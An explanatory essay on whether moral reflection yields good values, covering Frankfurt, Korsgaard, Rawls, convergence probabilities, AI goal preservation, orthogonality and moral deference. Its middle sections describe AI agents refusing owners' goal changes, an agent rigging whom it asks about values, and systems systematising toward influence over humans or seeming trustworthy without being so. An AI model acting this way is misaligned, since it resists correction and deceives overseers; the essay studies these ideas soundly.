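# Does moral reflection lead to good values? Self-enhancement, deference to wiser agents and the case for convergence

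## What is the argument that reflection leads to good values?

Moral reflection means examining one's own values with some readiness to change them. People do this when they ask whether an old loyalty is still deserved, or whether a rule they learned as children is fair. Some philosophers and forecasters expect that agents who reflect for long enough, and with good enough help, will end up with good values and act on them.

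To test the prediction in an extreme case, suppose that one person gains secure control of the whole world and has advisers far wiser than any human. These advisers are usually imagined as superintelligent AI systems, which greatly exceed human cognitive performance in almost every domain. Tyranny seems likely, since no court, rival or electorate can make this ruler behave well. But *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that a surprising number of readers of its drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a future close to the best achievable.

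Roughly, they argue that a ruler without rivals has little to gain from cruelty, and that with such advisers he need not stay ignorant of anything. Over decades or centuries, he will eventually wonder whether he is using his power well. The advisers can tell him, he will see that they are right, and he will change course. On this view, it matters little that few possible futures are good. Forethought gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet flying machines are common because engineers were trying to build them. People disagree about whether anyone so powerful would bother to question how he uses his power. But the same reasoning could apply to a whole society of reflective citizens, or to an AI system that revises its own goals, so the argument is worth stating in a form that does not depend on the ruler.

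### The four premises

1. Agents who become smarter, or who consult wiser agents, examine their values and are willing to change them.
2. Values that survive this examination are better than the earlier ones.
3. Different agents' reflections end close enough together.
4. Nothing fixes the outcome first.

If all four hold, the agents who shape the outcome will shape it well. But any one can fail while the others hold. A ruler might work hard at examining his values and end up with worse ones. Two rulers might each improve their values and still want incompatible worlds. A wise generation might inherit institutions that nobody can change any more, which writers on the long-term future call lock-in.

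The argument is about a single ruler, but it needs a premise about different agents because nobody knows who the ruler will be. If a landowner, a monk and a general would each choose a different world after reflection, then a good outcome depends on which of them happened to win power.

The premise about improvement also leaves open whether better values are good ones. A ruler who gives up torture but keeps slavery has better values than before, but they are still bad. How much further he must go depends on the standard for a good outcome. Forethought uses a high standard. It holds that, unless people make serious and coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the value they could achieve. On that assumption, "close enough" is a hard condition to meet, since two agents with very similar values might each regard the other's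 ideal world as mostly waste. Someone who would be content with a world free of hunger and torture can accept many more end points. Much of the disagreement about the argument probably comes from people having different standards in mind without noticing.

Forethought frames the question a little differently, asking whether most people with power would converge on an accurate view of the good and feel significant motivation to pursue it, given "reasonably good conditions". Those conditions exclude what the essay calls blockers, most obviously extinction and early lock-in. Evolutionary competition could also settle the future without anyone choosing it, and false beliefs about non-moral matters could win out because they spread more easily than true ones. The premise that nothing fixes the outcome in advance therefore has to rule out all of these, as well as a dictator's decree.

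### Endorsing a value on reflection

Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own values after examining them. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, described the capacity that makes this possible, the ability to form second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire, such as a smoker's wish that she did not want to smoke. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. In his example, a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them, but has no wish to take the drug, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

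Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He called creatures without them "wantons", and included all non-human animals, young children and some adults. According to lecture notes on the article from Pomona College, a wanton can be rational. A wanton addict may reason very well about how to get his drug and never care which of his desires wins. An unwilling addict who is no more intelligent wants to be free of the craving and feels it as an alien force. Becoming smarter therefore improves someone's reasoning but doesn't make them care about their own values.

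Endorsing a desire does not guarantee improvement either. Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition, and it is hard to see how his delight makes the craving any better. A question in the Pomona College notes is why anyone should stop at the second order, when a person could form volitions of a third or fourth. The same worry applies to values, because someone who approves of a desire can always question the standard she used.

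In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) made endorsement a test of moral authority. She asked why anyone must do what morality requires when doing it is hard. One answer, which she found in David Hume and the twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams, is that we first explain where our moral feelings come from. We then ask whether, knowing the true explanation, we still have reason to accept the moral demands that arise from them. If we do, morality passes the test of reflective endorsement.

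She gave an example of values that failed. Many people once treated "masculine" and "feminine" as ideals of conduct. Those who turned against the ideals complained that people who tried to live up to them did not flourish, rather than claiming that the ideals were false. When someone called aggressiveness unfeminine, they replied, "Let's not talk that way." This looks like moral improvement through reflection, and cases like it make the argument attractive.

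Another, less comfortable case of Korsgaard's concerns a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could suppress it. She hates injustice, but she has read Hume and believes that people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts generally tend to bring down the system of justice. Secretly suppressing this will would not have that effect, and would only pay for research. Her disapproval now seems to her poorly grounded, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

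Korsgaard concluded that the lawyer stops reflecting too early. If the lawyer may ask why disapproval should move her, she may also ask why usefulness should. Korsgaard took this to lead to Immanuel Kant's view, on which agents test every motive by asking whether they could will acting on it as a law. The case also raises a problem for the argument that reflection leads to good values, because in the story an honest person reasons her way out of her honesty without getting any fact about the consequences wrong. Someone who reflects halfway may be worse than someone who never started, so a defender of the argument has to explain how far reflection goes and why it goes that far.

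In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls described what it would mean for reflection to settle. He began from considered judgements, which are verdicts that people reach in calm conditions and hold with confidence, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. People then look for principles that would yield those verdicts. When a principle and a verdict clash, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until the principles and verdicts fit together. Rawls called the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

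Reflection can change both our principles and our judgements about particular cases. Suppose a manager believes that fairness means the same hours for everybody. When one of her staff asks to leave early for a month to look after a dying parent, she feels sure that she should agree. She trusts this judgement more than her principle, so she decides that fairness instead means giving equal weight to each person's needs. The new principle then leads her to think she was wrong last year to refuse a father who wanted time with his sick son, although the refusal had never troubled her before.

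Most people would say that her values improved. But the fit between her principles and her judgements does not show this by itself, because a bigot can also bring his principles and judgements into line. Rawls also left open whether everyone's adjustments would lead to the same reflective equilibrium.

### What "good" means in the conclusion

Whether someone in equilibrium has good values depends on what goodness is, and philosophers disagree about that. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Korsgaard says realists hold that moral claims are true when they correctly describe facts that in themselves give us reasons. If realism is right and slavery is wrong, it was wrong even in societies where everyone who had a say approved of it.

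Subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for an agent depends on that agent's attitudes, actual or idealised. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Other versions appeal to what you would prefer with better information and reasoning. A donor can then be wrong to value a charity if she would stop valuing it on learning that the director keeps the money. Theories of this idealised self have their own problems. Forethought notes that academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a weak form of realism, but contrasting the two is useful for the question of convergence.

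Philosophers also disagree about how moral judgement is linked to action. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, so a man who calls stealing wrong but feels no reluctance to steal does not really believe it. Externalists reply that he might believe it completely and not care. Forethought argues that neither view should make us confident that people will act on moral truth. If internalism is correct, people have a reason to avoid learning things that would motivate them to act against their own interests, which may be why lectures about giving to charity are unwelcome. If externalism is correct, people can accept that they ought to give and still choose not to.

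The argument also needs people to be motivated to promote the good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do whatever is best and being ready to change course on learning that something else is best. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is best. She has the *de dicto* motive if she would switch on learning that it is not, but she is promoting the good only *de re* if she would carry on regardless, because she cares about helping the poor in particular. A ruler who loves his nation's glory in this *de re* way will use superhuman advisers to get more glory.

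For a realist, the conclusion of the argument is that the ruler comes to value what is in fact valuable. His contentment with his values is at most evidence that he has succeeded. Convergence is relatively easy to reach on this view, since people who each discover the truth about something will agree about it. Motivating people to act on that truth is harder. Forethought thinks that the correct moral view, if there is one, would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien, so they might learn it and decline to act on it.

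A subjectivist has to specify whose good they mean. If the ruler's idealised preferences define what is good relative to him, then the right sort of reflection improves his values almost by definition. But everyone else has to live in the world he rules, and they have their own idealised preferences. A subjectivist citizen who hopes the ruler will turn out well is hoping that his reflection will lead to something she would endorse after her own. Forethought sees little reason to expect this from people who start with different preferences and also disagree about how to idealise them.

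The argument's weak point therefore depends on one's view of what goodness is. An optimist cannot rely on realism to claim that values will converge and also on subjectivism to claim that good values will be close to what the ruler already wants. Overall, Forethought judges that accurate and motivating convergence is more likely if realism is true, but far from assured even then.

### Why the premises must hold together

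Each of the four premises can sound fairly plausible, and the conclusion can still be improbable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives a probability of 0.8 to agents' examining their values and being willing to change them. Given that, she puts 0.7 on the surviving values being better. Given both, she puts 0.5 on different agents' ending close enough together, and given all three, 0.6 on nothing having fixed the outcome first. The argument then succeeds with probability

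0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168,

or about 17%. She thinks none of the premises less likely than a coin toss, and she should still bet heavily against the four together. To make the conclusion as likely as not, she would need an average of about 0.84 for each. Certainty that rulers are willing to reflect would help her less than one might expect, because it would raise the total only to 21%.

The premises are not independent, so each probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, someone might give convergence a probability of 0.3 in general but 0.5 if reflection improves values, since that would be some evidence of a common truth for people to find. The calculation should then use 0.5. Anyone who multiplies four separate intuitive estimates will probably get a result that is too low.

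In the illustration, 17% is the chance that a good outcome arrives by this route. The ruler might also have decent values from the start and never examine them, or people who do not converge might bargain so that each gets most of what they care about. If other routes had a one-in-five chance of working whenever this one failed, the total would be about 33%. Forethought thinks that if mostly great futures are a narrow target, the most likely way to reach one is partial convergence combined with trade, though only under the right conditions.

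In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Forethought reports that some of the arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate closer to 10%, and that deeper analysis then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

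## Does an agent that becomes smarter question its own goals?

Frankfurt's wanton addict could become much cleverer at getting his drug and still never ask whether he should want it. Some writers on artificial intelligence make the stronger claim that a clever agent with a definite goal usually has a reason to stop that goal from changing, whatever the goal is. If they are right, becoming smarter might even make an agent less willing to revise its values, since it would see more clearly what it would lose by a change and would be better at preventing one.

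### Why a clever agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Once such a system is capable enough, it can rewrite its own software, including its goal. Its future self will then act on whatever goal it has then, so a careless change could make everything it does afterwards bad by the standard of its current goal. Omohundro concluded that, odd cases aside, such systems will try to keep their goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, uses the word "drives" for tendencies like this one, which will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

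In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) called the same tendency goal-content integrity. He applied it only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will routinely drop a subgoal when it learns that something else works better.

Economists represent an agent's goals with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Suppose the agent can choose among several modifications to itself, one of which is to leave everything alone. It picks the modification m that maximises

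E[U | m],

which is the utility it expects if it makes modification m. The U in this formula is the agent's present utility function, even when m would replace it with another.

Imagine a robot whose only goal, U, is to play as many games of chess as possible. If it keeps U, it expects to play 100 games. Its owner proposes a new goal, V, which counts only games of checkers. With V, it would play 300 games of checkers and 5 of chess. The robot judges both options by U, which gives checkers no value, so keeping U is worth 100 and adopting V is worth 5. It therefore refuses. If the owner had proposed relieving human suffering instead, the robot would have made the same comparison and refused.

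This refusal is sometimes desirable. In one of Omohundro's examples, an arsonist suggests that a book-loving agent burn books. Most of us would want the agent to refuse, and an agent with excellent values would also need some protection against people who try to talk it into worse ones.

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to study themselves closely and work out exactly what their goals are, including how to weigh chess against checkers when they care about both. But they would do this to serve those goals better. The chess robot could approve of its goal of playing chess however often it examined it, because approving leads to more chess. It would pass a test of reflective endorsement without getting any closer to good values.

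Goal preservation is less of a problem for agents who want to promote the good *de dicto*, that is, whatever turns out to be good. If they learn that something else is best, they only have to change a subgoal, and they have a reason to preserve their willingness to do so. But an agent who lacks this motive has no reason to acquire it.

### Threats, bargains and uncertain goals

Agents can have good reasons to accept new goals. Suppose someone threatens to destroy the chess robot unless it takes up checkers, and the robot thinks the attempt would succeed with probability p. Refusing would then yield an average of 100 × (1 − p) games of chess, while giving in would still yield 5, so the robot should give in if p is above 0.95. Omohundro's later article *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives several similar cases. A system that has become very poor might take a marketer's money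 and learn to love promoting his products. A defeated military system might prefer changes that save some of its goals to complete destruction.

The usual example in these debates is an AI system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) imagined that a more powerful AI system captures this paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the paperclip maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The paperclip maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

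That change is an improvement only because the captor happened to care about ecosystems. A tyrant could make the same kind of offer to promote a bad goal. In these cases, an agent's new goal depends on who can threaten or reward it, and whether the goal is good doesn't affect the agent's decision.

Bargaining between equals looks a little more promising. Bostrom pointed out that an agent might miss out on deals because its partners can't trust it. It could solve this by making keeping its promises one of its final goals and letting the others check that it had done so. A selfish agent could come to value honesty for its own sake this way. Unfortunately, it could also become vengeful. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a taste for costly retaliation and then revealing it.

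Some final goals are about the agent's own goals. Bostrom's example is wanting to become someone who is moved by compassion, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by a second-order volition. An agent with this wish will reform itself, though we still have to explain where the wish came from. An agent might also delete part of its utility function to save memory, if that part takes up a lot of space and will probably never matter.

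Many agents don't know what their goals are. Bostrom thought this may often be why people seem happy to let their values drift. They would be changing their beliefs about what they value, and the calculation above gives them no reason to resist that. He accepted that people sometimes do change the values themselves. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, predicting that she will come to love it for its own sake. People with conflicting goals may also revise some of them to reduce the conflict.

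The calculation assumes that the agent has one definite U, which humans probably don't have. Omohundro argued that vague or inconsistent goals won't last. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, you can drive in circles forever, spending money without ending up anywhere you like better. Other agents can exploit such preferences, so a self-improving agent will want to remove them. I expect this pressure to be weaker than he suggested, since people rarely meet anyone who repeatedly exploits their inconsistent preferences, and Bostrom made much the same point about incoherent beliefs. But if Omohundro is right that agents make their goals consistent, there must be a period when the goals are still unsettled, and reflection during that period could have a large effect on what they become.

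### An agent that avoids learning what is right

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, showed that an agent that is unsure what to value may avoid learning which values are correct, or rig the process, even though it has something to learn from honest reflection. In his example, taken from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an agent gives equal probability to the view that only baking cakes is good and the view that only killing people is good. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which view is correct, and it will believe their answer.

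Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values, so that each cake and each death is worth half a point. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one, for 0.5 points. If it hears "death", it will cause three, for 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 point on average. If it causes three deaths without asking, it gets 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

The agent's mistake is to use its old values to judge what it will do after learning better ones. If it instead scores each outcome using the values it will hold at that point, a cake scores 1 when cake is right, and three deaths score 3 when death is right. Asking now scores 2 on average and not asking still scores 1.5, so the agent asks.

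The problem returns when the agent can predict the answer. If it is sure that the programmers will say "cake", then asking leads to one cake and is worth 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent stays half convinced that killing is good until it hears otherwise. Armstrong compared this to plausible deniability. If the agent could instead produce three cakes but only one death, it would be very keen to ask and might scheme to get the answer it wanted. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions. People behave similarly, as when someone who suspects that a frank friend would tell her to leave her well-paid job doesn't ring him.

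To rule this out, Armstrong proposed a condition that he called conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate set of values u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct).

The agent must not expect any action to change, on average, its confidence that a view is correct. It can still learn by asking, which might move its confidence in cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but it must think these outcomes equally likely. If it already knows that the answer will be "cake", its confidence in cake must already be 1.

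Even that condition is not enough. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of one thing and only one of the other, but hasn't yet found out which is which. It expects 1.5 points. If the programmers are going to tell it that the right option is the hard one, it would then make a single cake or cause a single death, for 1 point, so it would rather not hear this. The news still leaves each moral view at a probability of 0.5, so the condition holds. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any further fact, such as that cake is the hard option. He wasn't sure how to build an agent that meets this requirement, or whether the requirement is too strong to be useful.

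An agent that met this condition would not fear moral learning, but it would not especially want it either. It would examine values only to make better decisions. Designers could make the agent want moral learning, but then it would again have reason to fear some lessons. For example, it might avoid someone whose contrary opinion could make it less sure of what it had already learned.

Armstrong also described an agent that is indifferent to having its values changed. When the proper signal replaces its utility function u with v, it receives

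v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

where u→v means that the change goes through and u→u that it fails. The two added terms cancel whatever the agent stood to gain or lose. The chess robot expected 100 from keeping its goal and would expect 300 from checkers, so its new function is v − 300 + 100, which is again worth 100 on average. It has no reason to fight the change. It has no reason to prepare for it either, and the day before the switch it would burn every checkers board in the world for one more game of chess. Nor does it reflect. It accepts correction, and whether its values improve depends on whoever sends the signal.

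### The orthogonality thesis

Goal preservation doesn't settle whether sufficiently intelligent agents would only ever have decent goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that they need not, because it holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system, which may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

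Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which makes the thesis easier to defend than it first appears. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom replied that the man might still be a superb planner, and so highly intelligent in this sense.

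The orthogonality thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom argued that it doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Its mind might also be so alien that it contains nothing much like a belief or a desire. Even if moral realism is true and full rationality includes grasping the moral facts, a powerful planner could lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

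These arguments show that a highly intelligent agent could have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this but objects when people infer from it how likely hostile AI is. Bostrom noted that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system whatever goal we like. But he added that a system that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. He may be right, but the orthogonality thesis gives little support to this claim about engineering.

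### Does general intelligence include reflecting on goals?

Some philosophers think that the orthogonality thesis depends on too narrow a notion of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examined a common argument that AI might end humanity, which combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They accepted both premises, read charitably, but held that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In their view, an AI system that escapes control needs general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

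Müller and Cannon illustrated the gap with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about such a system assume it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, but that it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon found this limit arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that crushing the child isn't the point, and can leave the game when something more important comes up. They asked why a machine that can step back from the game far enough to think about its power supply couldn't step back further and ask whether to play.

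Müller and Cannon considered four possible answers. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do it. It might reflect but never revise its goals, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They replied that all four conflict with what we know about people, who sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

That is good evidence that an intelligent agent *can* revise its goals through reflection, but much weaker evidence that every intelligent agent would. Refuting the orthogonality thesis requires the universal claim, because the thesis only says that there could be exceptions.

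Häggström took the four answers in turn. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since by definition it would exceed us at almost everything, including ethical reasoning. He dismissed the idea that it might revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He left open whether it would bother to reflect. Humans seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, and "extrapolating wildly" one might expect superintelligent machines to do so even more, but the answer could depend on their design.

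His main disagreement was over goal revision. Suppose the paperclip maximiser wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges "better" by the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its goal.

Häggström replied to the complaint about an arbitrary line that a machine can consider a thought without being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence, for example, makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. To a system that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", so it will consider the proposition that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, and reject it as false. We could insist that "bad" means something else, such as less pleasure or more suffering. The machine can then agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on, because it doesn't care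 about that kind of badness.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal, he said, would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this was a bit circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which was part of what he was defending.

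The circularity matters because an agent's behavior may not reveal whether its goal is final. Two machines might behave identically for ten years, making paperclips, until one hears a good argument and turns to saving forests. Häggström would say that this machine had a different goal all along. He may be right, but nobody could have known that from watching it make paperclips. His reasoning shows that an agent with a fixed final goal would rarely give it up, but not how many of the agents we meet or build have such a goal.

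Häggström listed three conditions that would all have to hold for moral realism to lead a superintelligent machine to abandon its goal of making paperclips for morality's sake. There must be an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. He called the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave each condition an even chance, given the ones before it, would give all three together a probability of one in eight. Müller and Cannon traced the dispute to Immanuel Kant, who thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and to Hume, who denied this. They cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the same contrast in a 2010 article on superintelligence.

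Even this would not guarantee a good outcome for humans. Häggström noted that if the correct morality requires only that we maximise pleasure, a machine that obeyed it would turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Which faults would it repair?

Real AI systems may not have a neat utility function to protect. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligent AI to be disastrous, gave an argument that doesn't depend on one. They agreed that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, but argued that such a system will fix only what it already considers a flaw. If it doesn't care about human welfare, it probably won't consider that a flaw, and so it won't fix it.

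They compared this with people. Someone torn between spite and the wish to make peace may well choose peace as she grows wiser, because the wish for peace was already part of her. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably just become more dangerous. An AI system might contain conflicts with no human counterpart. It might tend both to feed its users' delusions and to make things up, and when it reflected on the tension, it would resolve it using other tendencies that were just as strange. Reflection could even remove a good trait. A system with something like human curiosity might decide it would do better to calculate the value of each piece of information, and delete its curiosity.

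One might try to avoid the problem by designing an agent that scores states of the world, acts on the scores, and occasionally revises them after reflection. It has no fixed goal to defend, so in that respect it is more like a person who changes her mind about ethics. But it has to start with some scores and some habits of reasoning. If these strongly affect where it ends up, Yudkowsky and Soares can ask their question again about the starting point. If they hardly matter, different agents should reach similar conclusions, but nobody can tell from the design alone whether they would.

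A more serious reply is that today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people who are criticising themselves, apologising or changing their minds. A system that learns to produce such writing probably has to learn something about the standards people use when they reflect. It may not apply those standards to itself, just as a con man can understand remorse without feeling it. Bostrom suggested that a digital copy of a human brain might keep the original person's motives even after being made far more intelligent, though he warned that the copying or the later changes could corrupt them. A model that learns from text inherits much less from humans than a copied brain would.

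Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes how a mixture of partly human values might change. Value systematization means coming to see one's earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who objects to various kinds of harm to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Ngo thinks people who do this trade off simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping the values they already have. Utilitarians, who want to maximise welfare, give up many ordinary moral intuitions for a simple theory.

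He expects advanced AI systems to pick up some values early in training that people approve of, such as honesty and obedience, and others that people reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it. A system might systematise human morality and cooperation with other AI systems into benevolence towards all agents. It might equally systematise emotional connection and the appearance of trustworthiness into a desire for influence over humans. So a good result is possible from a partly human starting point, but it can't safely be assumed.

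Ngo does doubt that such a system would end up wanting something as alien as paperclips. Its earlier versions would find that goal repellent, and if they were even as conservative as humans, they would hesitate to let their values change so far. Goal preservation is at work again, but here it protects values that are partly good. Ngo's point also weakens the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who assume that AI systems lack human motives by default. A system that had absorbed some of those motives would count at least some cruelty as a flaw. How much this helps depends on which values training produces, and on whether the system has them or has only learned to talk about them.

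Asking an AI system whether it questions its goals is a poor way to find out. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. It said it would like to remember earlier conversations and better understand ambiguity and emotion. They gave this answer little weight because language models will also claim to be hungry, or to have met someone while on holiday with an ex-wife. Developers make the problem worse when they reward answers that sound thoughtful, because a model can learn to express approval of its values whether or not they guide its behavior.

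Conduct is better evidence, but it also has limits. Ngo mentions a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning it. An AI system might likewise behave well for years and systematise its values only when it meets a new situation. Researchers can still test whether reflection changes what a model does now. They could have it sell used cars to simulated customers, include some cars with faults that an honest seller would mention, and count how often it mentions them. Then they could discuss honesty with it at length and repeat the sales. If the model then praises honesty more warmly but hides the faults just as often, the discussion has changed only how it talks about honesty.

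## When should one defer to a wiser adviser about values?

An agent that never questions its goals, or questions them badly, might still end up with good values by listening to someone who reflects well. The imagined ruler of the world, for example, doesn't have to be a philosopher if his advisers are. But he has to decide when to believe them, and many philosophers think there is something wrong with taking another person's word about right and wrong, even when that person is reliable.

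### Why moral deference seems odd

A patient behaves sensibly when she takes a pill because her doctor recommends it, even if she has no idea how it works. Matheson (2017) describes deferring as coming to believe something merely because you discover that someone else believes it, and holds that deferring to experts is generally fine. Paulina Sliwa, who defends moral testimony, uses the case of Eleanor to show why people distrust it. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat and has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a sensible friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Her new belief seems second-rate, even though the friend may be as reliable about ethics as the doctor is about pills.

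In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about streets. A user who can't decide whether the taste of a steak outweighs an animal's suffering types in the question and accepts the answer. Howell assumed that there are moral truths and that the app reliably reports them, but he still thought that deferring to it was a bad way to form moral beliefs.

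Some uses of the app are odder than others. Someone who asks whether she may eat fish might only need to know whether fish feel pain, which is a question for biologists. Someone else thinks she shouldn't lie and should honour her parents, and wonders what to say when they ask whether they were good parents. A priest, or the app, can weigh her own values for her. Howell found that somewhat troubling, and more so if she can't tell which of her values produced the answer. He was most troubled by foundational deference, in which people take on a value that is new to them and doesn't follow from any they already had. Unfortunately, the argument for good outcomes will often need foundational deference, because the other kinds can't improve a ruler who wants only his nation's glory.

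According to Alison Hills in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't grasp why. Hills treated this grasp as a set of abilities. If you have it, you can follow someone's explanation of why an act is wrong and give one in your own words. You can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and find the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. In Howell's example, a person who has merely read on her phone that it is wrong to hurt non-rational animals may not know what to think about animals that have no conception of themselves. A ruler would have this trouble constantly, because every law he passed on advice would raise cases that his advisers hadn't discussed.

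This doesn't seem to give people a reason to ignore reliable advice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies to Hills that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that people wouldn't necessarily understand more if they disregarded it. That seems right, since Eleanor can believe her friend today and keep looking for the reasons, and knowing the answer may help her find them. As Howell noted, we all start out by deferring to our elders.

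Howell also thought that understanding isn't all that matters. He described Urkel, a highly trained ethicist who has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the app whether needless pain is bad and whether to hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. He can work out and explain everything else from such answers. Ursula has no theories and struggles to follow other people's, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Urkel understands far more than Ursula, but she has something admirable that he lacks.

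In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argues that our unease about moral deference is a problem for moral realists. If there are moral facts as there are geographical ones, some people should know more of them than others, and everyone else should be able to ask those people, as we readily ask geographers. Our reluctance to do this in ethics suggests either that there are no moral facts or that something else gets in the way, such as doubt about who the experts are. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the reluctance to our view of other people as roughly our equals in moral judgement, since it is suspicious to defer to an equal about anything.

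If either of these explanations is correct, the suspicion should fade when the adviser is clearly wiser, but Howell doubted that it would. Hardly anyone disputes that torturing people for fun is wrong, so reliable advisers on that question are easy to find. Yet a man who believed it only because an adviser had told him would worry us more than Eleanor does.

Howell's own explanation is that someone who defers gets a moral belief without the rest of the character that goes with it in a virtuous person. A generous person has certain beliefs about giving, but she also notices when people need help, wants to help them and is glad when she has. You can learn from a critic that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and have no wish to hear it. A psychopath could learn from the app that suffering is bad and remain indifferent to it. Howell thinks the fault is in the person and not in the act of deferring,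 which he thinks is often the right thing to do.

For anyone who mainly wants the world to go well, a ruler who relies on his advisers' moral judgment may be good enough. His lack of moral motivation is a more serious problem than his reliance on others, because he may believe his advisers and still not act on what they tell him.

### What refusing to defer costs other people

Someone who insists on making up her own mind may preserve her moral understanding but put other people at risk of being wronged. David Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, appealed to this kind of risk in his reply to critics of deference. He argued that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise our risk of doing wrong. If asking a moral expert would lower that risk, then deferring to her can be admirable and even obligatory. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, added that people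 take moral advice all the time and usually think they are right to.

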